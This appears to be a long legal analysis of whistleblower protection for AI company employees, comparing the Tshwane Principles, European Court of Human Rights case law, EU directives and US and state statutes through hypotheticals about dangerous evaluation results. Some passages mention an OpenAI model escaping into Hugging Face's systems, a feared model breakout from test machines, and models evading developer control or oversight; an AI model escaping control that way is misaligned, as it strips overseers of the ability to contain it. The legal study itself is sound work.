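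Principle 41 broadly protects anyone who meets the conditions. Nobody may prosecute her for the disclosure or sue her over it, even for defamation. Her employer may not dismiss, demote or transfer her, open a retaliatory investigation, damage her reputation, revoke her security clearance, or threaten any of these. The ban also protects people who may make a disclosure or whom the employer suspects of having made one. An oversight body should be able to prevent retaliation and, if it happens, order reinstatement, back pay "and related benefits", legal costs and compensation. The Principles do not specify whether those benefits include shares.

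If the authority acts against the worker, it must show that its action was "unrelated to the disclosure". Unlike the rule that Ganz and Koch recommend, Principle 41 does not require her to show first that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal.

Any agreement to waive or limit the engineer's protection is void, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. Some American statutes contain similar rules. Her NDA would still bind her in general, but the company could not use it against a protected disclosure.

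### When a disclosure misses a condition

Suppose the engineer went to a newspaper on the first day and a court found that none of the four situations applied. She would lose the right, but Principle 43 would still give her a public-interest defence. The same defence covers information that fits none of the eleven categories. In weighing disclosure against secrecy, prosecutors as well as judges should consider five factors:

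- whether she disclosed more than was reasonably necessary
- how much harm the disclosure caused or risked to the public interest
- whether she had reasonable grounds to believe that it would be in the public interest
- whether she tried to follow the procedures for a protected disclosure
- whether urgent circumstances justified it

The short deadline would help her on urgency. Her motive is not among the factors.

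Principle 46 covers people for whom even this defence fails. They should not face criminal penalties for a public disclosure, although they may lose their clearance or their job. The drafters evidently expected governments to resist this, because they added conditions for states that keep such penalties. Those states should limit the penalties to narrow categories of information set out in law, and to disclosures that pose a real and identifiable risk of significant harm. The penalty should be proportionate to the harm, and the accused should be able to use the public-interest defence.

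One example of such a category is intellectual property in which the government has an ownership interest and whose disclosure could harm national security. That could include a model built under a defence contract, but it would not include a commercial model owned entirely by the company, however dangerous its details were.

European practice is closer to these conditions than to the general rule against criminal penalties. The Open Society Justice Initiative and an academic at the University of Copenhagen surveyed twenty European countries and found that all had criminal penalties for disclosing classified information. Ten required the government to prove actual or probable harm, and three more let the accused point to the absence of harm. For most AI staff, however, dismissal is a more likely penalty than prison, and Principle 46 does not prevent it.

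### The comparison with Strasbourg

The table compares the right in Principles 37 to 41 with the European Court of Human Rights' method.

| | Tshwane Principles | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Irrelevant, unless the disclosure was knowingly untrue | One of the six criteria; a grudge or hope of gain weakens protection |
| Proof | Reasonable grounds; no supporting evidence required | Careful checking, as far as circumstances allow |
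| Order of channels | Free choice between internal and oversight channels; the public only on stated conditions | A superior or competent authority first, with exceptions |
| Who judges the harm, and when | The speaker, before going public; a court can review whether her belief was reasonable | Judges, afterwards, counting all the harmful effects |
| Burden of proof | The authority must show that its action was unrelated to the disclosure | The state must show convincingly that the restriction was necessary |
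| Effect of contracts | They cannot waive or limit the protection | The duty of confidentiality counts in the weighing |

The central difference is in who weighs the harm against the public interest. Under Principle 40(c), a court asks whether the speaker reasonably believed that the public interest outweighed the harm, so the judges may disagree with her and still protect her. The Strasbourg Court can weigh the two itself, and she loses if it finds that the harm was greater.

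A test of reasonable belief matters most in close cases, where it would tend to favour the speaker. The judges in *Halet*, for example, were divided, and it would be hard to call a belief unreasonable when so many judges shared it. Anyone harmed by a reasonable but mistaken disclosure would have to bear that harm, because Principle 41 would bar a claim against the speaker.

The burdens of proof also concern different things. Under the Principles, the dispute is about why the employer acted. If it admitted dismissing the engineer for a protected disclosure, she would win. A company could admit this in a French court applying the Strasbourg criteria and still argue that the dismissal was justified.

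### How different are the two approaches?

When conditions are fixed in advance, legislators do much of the weighing of interests as they write them. The European Court of Human Rights records in *Halet* that Luxembourg's government made this point about the European Union's directive on whistleblowers. The directive does not ask a court to assess the damage to the employer in each case. The government argued that the directive takes account of that damage by limiting what people may disclose and when they may do so publicly. The Tshwane Principles work in the same way, allowing free access to oversight bodies, where secrets are fairly safe, and putting most of the conditions on public disclosure.

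The Principles also leave some weighing to the courts. Principle 40(c) requires the speaker to weigh the interests herself, and a judge who reviews whether her belief was reasonable will need some view of how strong those interests were. Under Principle 43, the court does all the weighing, using factors that overlap with the Guja criteria.

The European Court of Human Rights starts from the right to freedom of expression, and a whistleblower who has carefully checked her information can keep her protection even if the information later proves wrong. This is close to a reasonable-belief test, but it applies to the accuracy of the information, not to the balance of benefit and harm.

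The approaches differ more in where they leave the employee uncertain. Under the Principles, she can best predict whether she will be protected if she reports to an oversight body, and she is less certain if she goes public or misses a condition. Under the Strasbourg criteria, motive can count against her wherever she reports, as it did for the EDF-GDF employee who wrote to the prefect. The Principles are therefore clearer on whether an engineer can safely contact a regulator.

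### Reasons to prefer a list

Buckland and Wills argue that the law should define wrongdoing broadly but unambiguously. People who hold classified information often cannot show it to an independent lawyer before they act, so they must be able to apply the law themselves. An AI employee may be in a similar position if she fears that her NDA forbids her to show a lawyer the results.

The Tshwane Principles also call for protection to be automatic once a disclosure fits a category and goes through a proper channel. Otherwise, the authorities could cite national security after the event to justify punishing someone who had exposed torture, for example. AI companies could similarly argue that a disclosure had helped a foreign competitor. Protection also should not depend on how serious the allegation is. The people who receive a report can decide whether it deserves an investigation, and an employee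 who has seen only one set of test results is poorly placed to judge.

Kagiaros, a human-rights lawyer, compared three ways to treat intelligence officials who disclose secrets: banning all outside disclosures, exempting disclosures whenever the public interest outweighs the security concerns, and protecting an exhaustive list of disclosures. He concluded that the list best protected both free speech and security, "in spite of its deficiencies". This supports the Tshwane approach, but he was comparing rules for intelligence officials, not company employees. A bad disclosure by an intelligence official can get people killed, which makes clear limits especially valuable to the state as well.

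Kampourakis (2020), in *Protecting National Security Whistleblowers in the U.S. and in the ECtHR*, argues that American and Strasbourg law focus too much on whistleblowing as an individual's freedom of speech, and proposes treating it as an institutional matter. This criticism may also apply to the Tshwane Principles. Principle 40(c) depends even more on the individual than Strasbourg law does, because it makes the whistleblower's belief decisive. Principle 39 is less open to the criticism because it requires states to create bodies that can act on what whistleblowers tell them.

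### Objections to the Tshwane list

A list can be too narrow. Suppose an employee found that a chatbot gave subtly slanted answers about an election. This would not put anyone's health or safety at risk, and it might not be a crime. One of the typical categories that Buckland and Wills found in national laws, "other matters in the public interest", would cover this case, but Principle 37 has no such category. The employee would have to argue that the slant violated a human right or rely on the uncertain public-interest defence.

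The list in Principle 37 can also be too loose. It includes "mismanagement", where Buckland and Wills write of "significant mismanagement". It also includes "dangers to public health and safety" without saying how serious the danger must be, and an AI company could fairly complain that almost any powerful model poses some danger. This objection is weaker for reports to an oversight body, which can dismiss a trivial complaint without anyone else learning the company's secrets, than for public disclosures, where the company has to rely on the extra conditions in Principle 40.

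Even clear categories can lead to disputes about whether a particular act was wrong. Edward Snowden disclosed American government surveillance programmes. Kagiaros notes that a federal judge ruled in December 2013 that the policy Snowden had revealed was lawful; an appeals court disagreed in 2015. Buckland and Wills concede the difficulty and ask whether it is wrongdoing when a service collects information under an interpretation of national law. AI staff would face the same problem. The engineer and her manager have read the same results but disagree about whether they show a danger. The requirement of reasonable grounds lets her act without settling that disagreement, but she cannot know how a judge will see it.

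The most serious objection is that rules for state secrets may not suit private companies. The Principles rest on the public's right to information that public authorities hold, and the public has no general right to a company's files. So Principle 40(c) and the factor on harm in Principle 43 mention only "harm to the public interest". If a legislature copied these words into a law for private employers, a company's loss of a valuable trade secret might not count, unless a court treated the protection of trade secrets as a public interest in itself. In *Halet*, by contrast, the Court counted the damage to PwC and its clients.

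The Open Society Justice Initiative's Tshwane Principles include commercial confidentiality among the interests that may limit access to information. But they did not need to specify how much weight it should have when an employee of an ordinary company warns the public.

### The Council of Europe's version for private employers

The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014) does cover private employers. It contains a recommendation by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, and a commentary. The recommendation is not binding, and each state may adapt it. It covers paid and unpaid workers in the public and private sectors, including those who have left. A state may also cover people who learned of a threat while applying for a job.

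States should specify what people may report, including at least violations of law and human rights and risks to public health and safety and to the environment. The commentary's reason, which defenders of the Tshwane list share, is that people should be able to understand what the law covers and make an informed decision. An AI engineer's report of a lawful but dangerous release would fall within the recommended minimum, whether or not her company worked for the government.

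Several other provisions resemble the Tshwane Principles. A person who was mistaken should stay protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was accurate, and the commentary makes motive irrelevant. An employer should not be able to use any contract, including a settlement agreement, to prevent or punish a disclosure in the public interest. If the worker gives reasonable grounds to believe that she suffered retaliation, the employer must prove otherwise. She should also be able to get interim relief, a temporary order while the case continues, which could matter more to someone who has just lost her salary than an award several years later.

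The Council of Europe moved closer to the Strasbourg method on disclosure channels. Its recommendation sets no order between telling the employer, a regulator or the public, and leaves the choice to "the individual circumstances of each case". This gives the engineer more freedom than Principle 40, which lets her go to the press only on stated conditions, but leaves her less certain when she may use it. If her company had an internal system and she went public without using it, a court could take this into account when deciding how much protection or compensation to give her. The commentary adds that the employer may not rely on this rule to dismiss her. It also sets out the six Guja criteria for disclosures to the public.

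The recommendation also handles mixed military and commercial work more neatly. States may apply stricter rules to national security information, but according to the commentary, these rules apply to the information, not to a category of people, and may not leave a whistleblower without any protection or possible defence. An engineer who worked on both kinds of project would keep the ordinary protection for what she learned about the commercial one. The commentary summarises the Tshwane Principles as guidance for the stricter rules.

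Some parliamentarians wanted firmer rules. PACE's legal affairs committee later called on the governments to start negotiating a convention on whistleblowers, which would bind the states that ratified it.

The commentary also recognises a private employer's interest in its secrets. It states that there is little or no legal basis for acting against someone who raises a concern inside the company, since she has broken no confidence. Once the information leaves the company, the state has to balance the employer's interests, including its intellectual property, against the public's interest in being protected from harm. Restrictions on whistleblowers should be "no more than necessary". An AI company and its engineer could both accept that standard and still disagree about whether she may publish a test result.

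## The case for confidentiality: trade secrets and the employer's interests

An employer who thinks confidentiality should normally prevail would begin with the engineer's promise of secrecy and ask why a court should release her from it.

### What a company stands to lose

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), gives the economic argument in its recitals, or opening paragraphs. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it. They value trade secrets as much as patents, and small companies depend on them even more. If people could freely take secrets and pass them on, companies would lose the advantage of being first and would invest less. This argument applies well to AI developers, because a rival that learned how a company trained its model could skip the failed experiments.

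A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, also need protection because anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the copy back. This part of the employer's case is the easiest to accept, since an employee can warn the public about a model without giving anyone the weights.

Colleagues also need to trust each other. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that "mutual trust and good faith" should prevail under an employment contract, though it adds that employees do not owe absolute loyalty. Safety testers have to write down what went wrong, including suspicions they cannot yet support. If they expect their reports to reach a newspaper, they may write less, and managers may show the reports to fewer people, either of which would make a danger harder to notice.

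Secrets may also belong to other people. When Luxembourg's government defended Halet's conviction before the European Court of Human Rights, it argued that the leak had harmed PwC, the clients who had entrusted PwC with their data, and the public interest in professional secrecy. Halet was bound by statute as well as by his contract, like a doctor who reveals a patient's information. PwC had claimed only one symbolic euro, but the government answered that a victim may prefer recognition to money and that such damage is hard to measure.

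The government argued that whistleblower protection was an exception. It warned that if the protection covered everyone who disclosed another example of something already under debate, no client of such a firm would be safe, and disclosures could extend to a director's personal assets. The government also saw no reason to rank an employee's rights above the employer's from the start.

It also rejected a more lenient test for private employees. It conceded that civil servants might owe a stricter duty of confidentiality, but argued that what they know is also more likely to matter to the public. Media Defence disagreed, arguing that loyalty should count for less in a private company because the company's aim is profit.

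Although Halet won, the argument about clients still matters, because the judgment requires courts to count harm to third parties. For AI companies, the argument is strongest for users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and an employee who leaked those conversations would harm people with no part in the dispute. A test result usually contains nothing told in confidence, and an engineer's duty to keep it secret will often come only from her contract. The government's assumption that information held by private companies matters less to the public is also weak when a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the most capable models.

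### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings could do harm if published, regardless of who owned them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described an example in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said publicly that there was no immediate threat and urged a faster move to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

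Until other organisations have replaced the older cryptography, a full account could help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that he had been briefed and called the move urgent but could not yet give all the details.

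Companies publish some findings of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The two cases suggest that a reasonable test is whether someone could use the details to do harm before others could protect themselves. Under that test, the engineer's detailed biological results should probably stay secret for a long time, because defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build than a software update.

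### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means.

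The European Union uses a similar definition, under which the information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information. According to a recital, information has commercial value if, for example, disclosing it would probably harm the company's financial interests or ability to compete.

Model weights clearly qualify as trade secrets if the company keeps them to itself, but not if it has released them for download. Training methods qualify as long as rivals do not know them. Unreleased evaluation results usually qualify too, because a rival could learn from them how capable the model is and which safeguards failed.

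The conclusion of an evaluation is harder to classify. A rival gains little from hearing only that a model is dangerous, so an American company might struggle to show that this fact has value because it is secret. A European company could point to the sales it would lose if the conclusion became public. But developers sometimes announce such conclusions themselves. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, before a broad release of its Astra model, OpenAI announced that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

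The engineer would face the same problem if she left the documents at work and wrote from memory. Facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. European law does not treat the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work as trade secrets, so she could still use her general knowledge of how to test a model.

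An American company can sue an employee who discloses a trade secret for the losses this causes and for any unjust gain from it. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, a court can add up to twice that amount, plus legal fees. Criminal theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but the prosecutor must prove that she intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret. That would be hard to prove against an engineer who took no money and only wanted to warn people.

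### The American exception

In 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity for certain disclosures, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. To use its main provision, the engineer must meet three conditions:

1. She discloses the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
2. She does so in confidence.
3. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

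If she meets all three conditions, she has no criminal or civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. If she sues her employer for retaliating against her because she reported a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it is filed under seal.

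Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. A reference to a company policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. The rule covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and it applies to contracts made or updated after the law took effect in May 2016. An employer that gives no notice can still sue the employee for its losses, but it cannot recover the additional damages or its legal fees.

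The immunity does not stop the company from dismissing the engineer or excuse breaking into files she had no right to see. Some employers' advisers still consider it too generous. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) calls it one of the Act's more controversial provisions and a serious risk for companies. But the first decision to grant immunity, described in Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, involved a dismissed manager who had kept company trade secrets and disclosed some of them to her own attorney.

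A disclosure to the press does not qualify, because a journalist is neither an official nor an attorney and publication is not confidential. It is unclear whether a disclosure to an outside evaluator, a private organisation that tests AI models, qualifies. The word "indirectly" might help the engineer if the evaluator agreed to pass her report to an official in confidence, but it would help much less if she only wanted the evaluator's opinion of her results.

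The immunity's most serious gap for AI staff concerns dangers that break no law. The engineer must suspect a violation, though she need not prove it. The cryptographic findings show the difficulty, because a mathematical weakness breaks no law. Anthropic and OpenAI were free to report their own findings, but if a company had kept such a finding to itself, it is unclear whether an employee who told the government could have relied on the immunity.

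The word "solely" could be a problem even for an engineer who did suspect a violation. If she had also told colleagues that she hoped to delay the release, the company could argue that she had a second purpose. Her position would be stronger if she first showed the results to a lawyer in confidence to find out whether they pointed to a violation.

### The European exceptions

Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive covers more kinds of conduct and does not limit who may receive the information. A court must dismiss a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, necessary disclosures to workers' representatives, and protecting a legitimate interest recognised by law.

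The Directive does not define "misconduct" or "wrongdoing", but they presumably include some legal conduct, since the article lists illegal activity separately. A company that concealed a test result from its own board might well be guilty of misconduct. It is less clear that a manager who read the result and honestly judged the safeguards adequate has done anything wrong. The engineer would therefore face much the same argument as she would in Strasbourg over the word "reprehensible".

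Two recitals could help her. One allows courts to make an exception for someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that she met the Directive's criteria. Under the other, trade secret remedies should not undermine public safety, and judges should be able to weigh third parties' interests as well as those of the two sides. Recitals guide judges in interpreting a directive but do not create rights.

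Article 5 is stricter about a discloser's purpose than the Tshwane Principles but looser than the American immunity. Someone who leaked a report to help a competitor would fail the test. But the article does not require the public interest to be the person's only purpose, so an engineer who also resented her manager could still qualify.

Article 5 only defeats a trade secrets claim and would not save the engineer's job. For that she would need the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the directive also covers reports of breaches that are very likely to occur.

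The Trade Secrets Directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU law allows it, and the EU used this provision to link it to the Whistleblower Directive. If the engineer meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions, her disclosure of a trade secret is lawful and she does not need Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. She must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, but she does not have to prove a public-spirited motive. Under a recital, a company that sues her has the burden of showing that she did not meet the conditions. If her warning does not concern a breach in a field the Whistleblower Directive covers, she has to rely on Article 5 and its test of purpose.

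European law also gives more protection to employees who copy documents. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains that a protected person is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. According to a recital of the directive, this immunity can cover an employee who copies documents she may lawfully read, even if her contract makes them company property.

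The result may still depend on the country. Dubey (2026) compares the Trade Secrets Directive with the American Act and argues that different national procedures leave significant gaps in legal certainty. Dubey writes about companies that trade across borders, but employees of an AI company with staff in Paris and Dublin would face the same problem.

### One evaluation report, disclosed in three ways

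Suppose the engineer has her results in an evaluation report, which contains the testers' questions, the model's answers, the scores, and how the testers got past the safeguards. She could hand over the whole report, write a summary that gives the scores and describes the weakness in general terms but leaves out the questions and answers, or warn only that the company's own tests had found a serious biological danger and that the release was two weeks away.

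| | American immunity | Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | Covers a confidential report of a suspected violation to an official or attorney; does not cover the press | Hard to justify for pages that reveal no misconduct | Covers only what she reasonably believed necessary to reveal a breach |
| Summary | Same conditions as for the whole report | Easier to justify, if it reveals misconduct and she acted in the public interest | Easier to justify, if it concerns a listed breach and she used a permitted channel |
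| Bare warning | Probably not needed, because the warning may contain no trade secret | Often not needed, though the company could argue that the conclusion itself is secret | Still useful against dismissal, on the same conditions as the summary |

The American immunity does not depend on how much an employee discloses. If she meets its conditions, she may give an official every page, but it does not cover disclosure to a newspaper, even of a summary. European law gives her a reason to disclose less, because a recital to the Whistleblower Directive withdraws protection from "superfluous information", meaning anything she had no reasonable grounds to think necessary.

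How much disclosure is necessary depends on who receives it. A regulator may need the questions and answers to check the testers' scoring, but newspaper readers do not. The engineer could therefore have good grounds for giving an agency the whole report but not for publishing it.

The bare warning is the safest of the three under trade secret law, although it may still breach her NDA. It is also the easiest to deny, because nobody outside the company can check it. The joint statement on cryptography gave the public little more than a warning, but two leading AI companies had signed it and the National Security Agency had already called for the same move. An engineer speaking alone has no comparable authority. Her warning would be more credible if an agency had the full report and could confirm it.

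### What the employer's case leaves open

Employers have the strongest case for confidentiality over model weights, users' conversations and instructions that an attacker could follow. A public safety warning seldom needs to include any of these, so they justify limits on what an employee discloses much better than they justify a ban on disclosure. Even advice written for employers reflects part of this. An article on JD Supra about Halet's case advises companies that they can and should still impose confidentiality duties, provided that staff remain free to blow the whistle as national law permits.

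Secure government channels address another part of the case for confidentiality. The European Union requires authorities to keep reports confidential and to prevent unauthorised staff from reading them. Its *Provisions applicable to internal and external reporting* also bar authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up a report. A company could fairly reply that every extra copy gives hackers another target. That risk is a reason to send an agency the evaluation report without the weights and to make sure the agency can store it safely, but it is a weak reason to send nothing, given that Anthropic and OpenAI shared findings about the internet's own security with the US government.

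Confidentiality can also hide information that regulators need. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes courts that denied defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. She also cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to federal inquiries. Many of the people consulted for the European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* suggested that overly restrictive confidentiality rules could undermine public scrutiny.

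The Trade Secrets Directive preserves rules that require companies to give secrets to public authorities, so a company may argue that regulators can demand what they need. But an official has to suspect that an evaluation report exists before asking for it, and where no rule requires the company to volunteer the report, an employee may be the only person who will mention it.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They may have good security reasons for doing so, and nothing in the statement suggests a delay. But if a company did delay reporting such a finding for months, its employees would know, and they could tell an official about the delay without revealing how the attack worked.

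## Must the danger be illegal? United States law on AI safety disclosures

An employee who tells an official about a danger her company has kept quiet may lose her job for it. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she needs one that prohibits firing her for making the report. Most of the laws she might use apply only if she believes someone has broken the law.

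The escape of OpenAI's model into Hugging Face's systems suggests a harder example than the engineer's biological results. In this hypothetical, set some months before any such incident, a systems administrator at a frontier developer in San Francisco maintains the isolated computers on which the company tests a model's hacking skills. He believes the model could break out, but his managers disagree. He tells a federal agency in confidence, and the company fires him. The model has not escaped, and he cannot name a law that the company has broken.

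### Federal law covers some industries but not AI

Private employees have no federal whistleblower protection unless a specific statute provides it, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has passed these statutes one industry or subject at a time. One statute applies to employers generally, but it protects only complaints to the government about workplace safety.

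A few of these laws already protect warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken. Bullock and Arnold give the example of railway workers, who may report "hazardous safety or security conditions". The Whistleblower Protection Act goes further and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers only federal employees, so a researcher at a government laboratory could use it but the administrator could not.

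Employees of federal contractors are better protected than most private employees. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, contractors may not punish employees for certain disclosures, including those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI company that sells to the government is a contractor, so its staff may already have a federal right to report a danger that breaks no law. But the statute also lists who may receive the report, including members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement officials and the officials who oversee the contract. A technical agency with no role in the contract is not on the list. The company might also argue that Congress meant only dangers connected with the government's work. A Senate bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House's schedule on 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

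Where no statute applies, an employee may still be able to sue under the common law, which judges make through their decisions. In most states, an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy", and this rule sometimes protects employees who warn about public safety. LawAI cautions that employees often cannot predict the result, even with a lawyer's help, because so much depends on how a particular court views the facts of the case. Halet faced much the same uncertainty in Strasbourg.

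### California's general rule requires a violation

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is the most important existing statute for their staff. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information she discloses shows a violation of a federal, state or local rule. She may give the information to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

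The section is broad in some respects. It covers all employees and applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so the engineer's report would not lose protection merely because making it was part of the job.

But she does need a law or regulation in mind, because section 1102.5 does not apply unless the release breaks one. LawAI makes this point about a nearly identical case.

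This rule has some merit. It lets legislators decide which business conduct is wrong, and employers and employees can both look up what the law prohibits. Officials can also enforce the law when they receive a report of a violation, but they may have no power to act on a danger that is lawful.

Legislators and courts can take years to decide whether a new technology is legal. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. At first, nobody could be sure whether its practices were illegal. By the time courts had settled that, new services were using slightly different technology, and lower courts held those services to be legal until the Supreme Court intervened. Bullock and Arnold also describe an AI company that knows its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that are easy to evade, and misdescribes its test results in public. After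 a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might well find a crime in this. An employee who wants to prevent the disaster has to decide whether to report the conduct much earlier, when nobody can tell her if it is criminal.

### New York and Illinois protect warnings of danger

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses conduct that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until an amendment took effect in January 2022, the law protected her only if the conduct was actually illegal and also created such a danger.

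The section covers current employees, former employees and many independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, including a federal agency, and they may refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious or that her supervisor would destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, she has two years to sue, and a court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

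Illinois, like New York, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. LawAI notes that the Illinois statute covers all employees in the state. The engineer would therefore have a stronger claim under either state's general employment law than under that of California, where her industry is based.

New York has also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not itself ban retaliation. It helps whistleblowers indirectly, because once it is in effect, a developer's staff can report a breach of it under section 740 without having to show that the breach was dangerous.

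### What SB 53 adds in California

California partly filled the gap in its own law with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It added whistleblower rules to the Labor Code for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

These rules cover far fewer people than section 1102.5 does, because they apply only to staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI had praised an early draft for also covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but the legislature left those groups out of the final version.

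A covered employee may report a lawful danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

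1. Giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's case fits this definition well, because a model that significantly helps someone make a biological weapon falls under the first item. She would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, and that is not hard to argue for a biological attack. She has therefore probably had a right in California since January 2026 to warn a federal authority, even though the release is lawful.

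Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. It was criticising the bill as introduced, which set the threshold at more than 100 victims. The legislature halved that number but did not add conventional explosives to the list, so an employee who reported this danger would probably still be unprotected.

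A covered employee may tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, and the company must send her monthly updates on its investigation. The company must also show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

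If a company punishes an employee for a protected disclosure, SB 53 applies the burden of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend. A court can award her legal fees and issue a temporary order while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 does not entitle her to a multiple of her lost pay.

SB 53's transparency rules may help more people than its definition of catastrophe. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks California law. Covered employees can report the violation under SB 53 without showing any danger, and all other employees can report it under section 1102.5.

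The administrator's best argument is that the company broke its own framework. If the company promised in the framework to isolate dangerous models during tests and did not do so, he has a violation to report, even if a breakout would never injure 50 people. But his protection then depends on what the company chose to write. Staff can hold the company to more promises if the framework is detailed, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep it vague.

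### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still urging Congress to pass it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their role. They could report AI-related violations of federal law, or failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold add a third category, security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or a criminal steal a model's weights or a company's technical secrets.

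Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, set out who may receive a report. Outside the company, an employee can report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the employee can report to a supervisor or to anyone they believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, the burden of proof works as it does under SB 53, and no contract could waive the employee's rights.

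An employee who won would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes the costs of the case. She could bring her claim up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the relevant facts if that is later, with an absolute limit of ten years.

The bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add it. Based on the pay figures for Anthropic's engineers, double pay for one year would be about $480,000 to $624,000 if "pay" meant everything except equity, compared with a normal package of about $557,000. The doubling would roughly make up for the missing equity, but it would add little as a penalty and would not cover a rise in the value of the shares.

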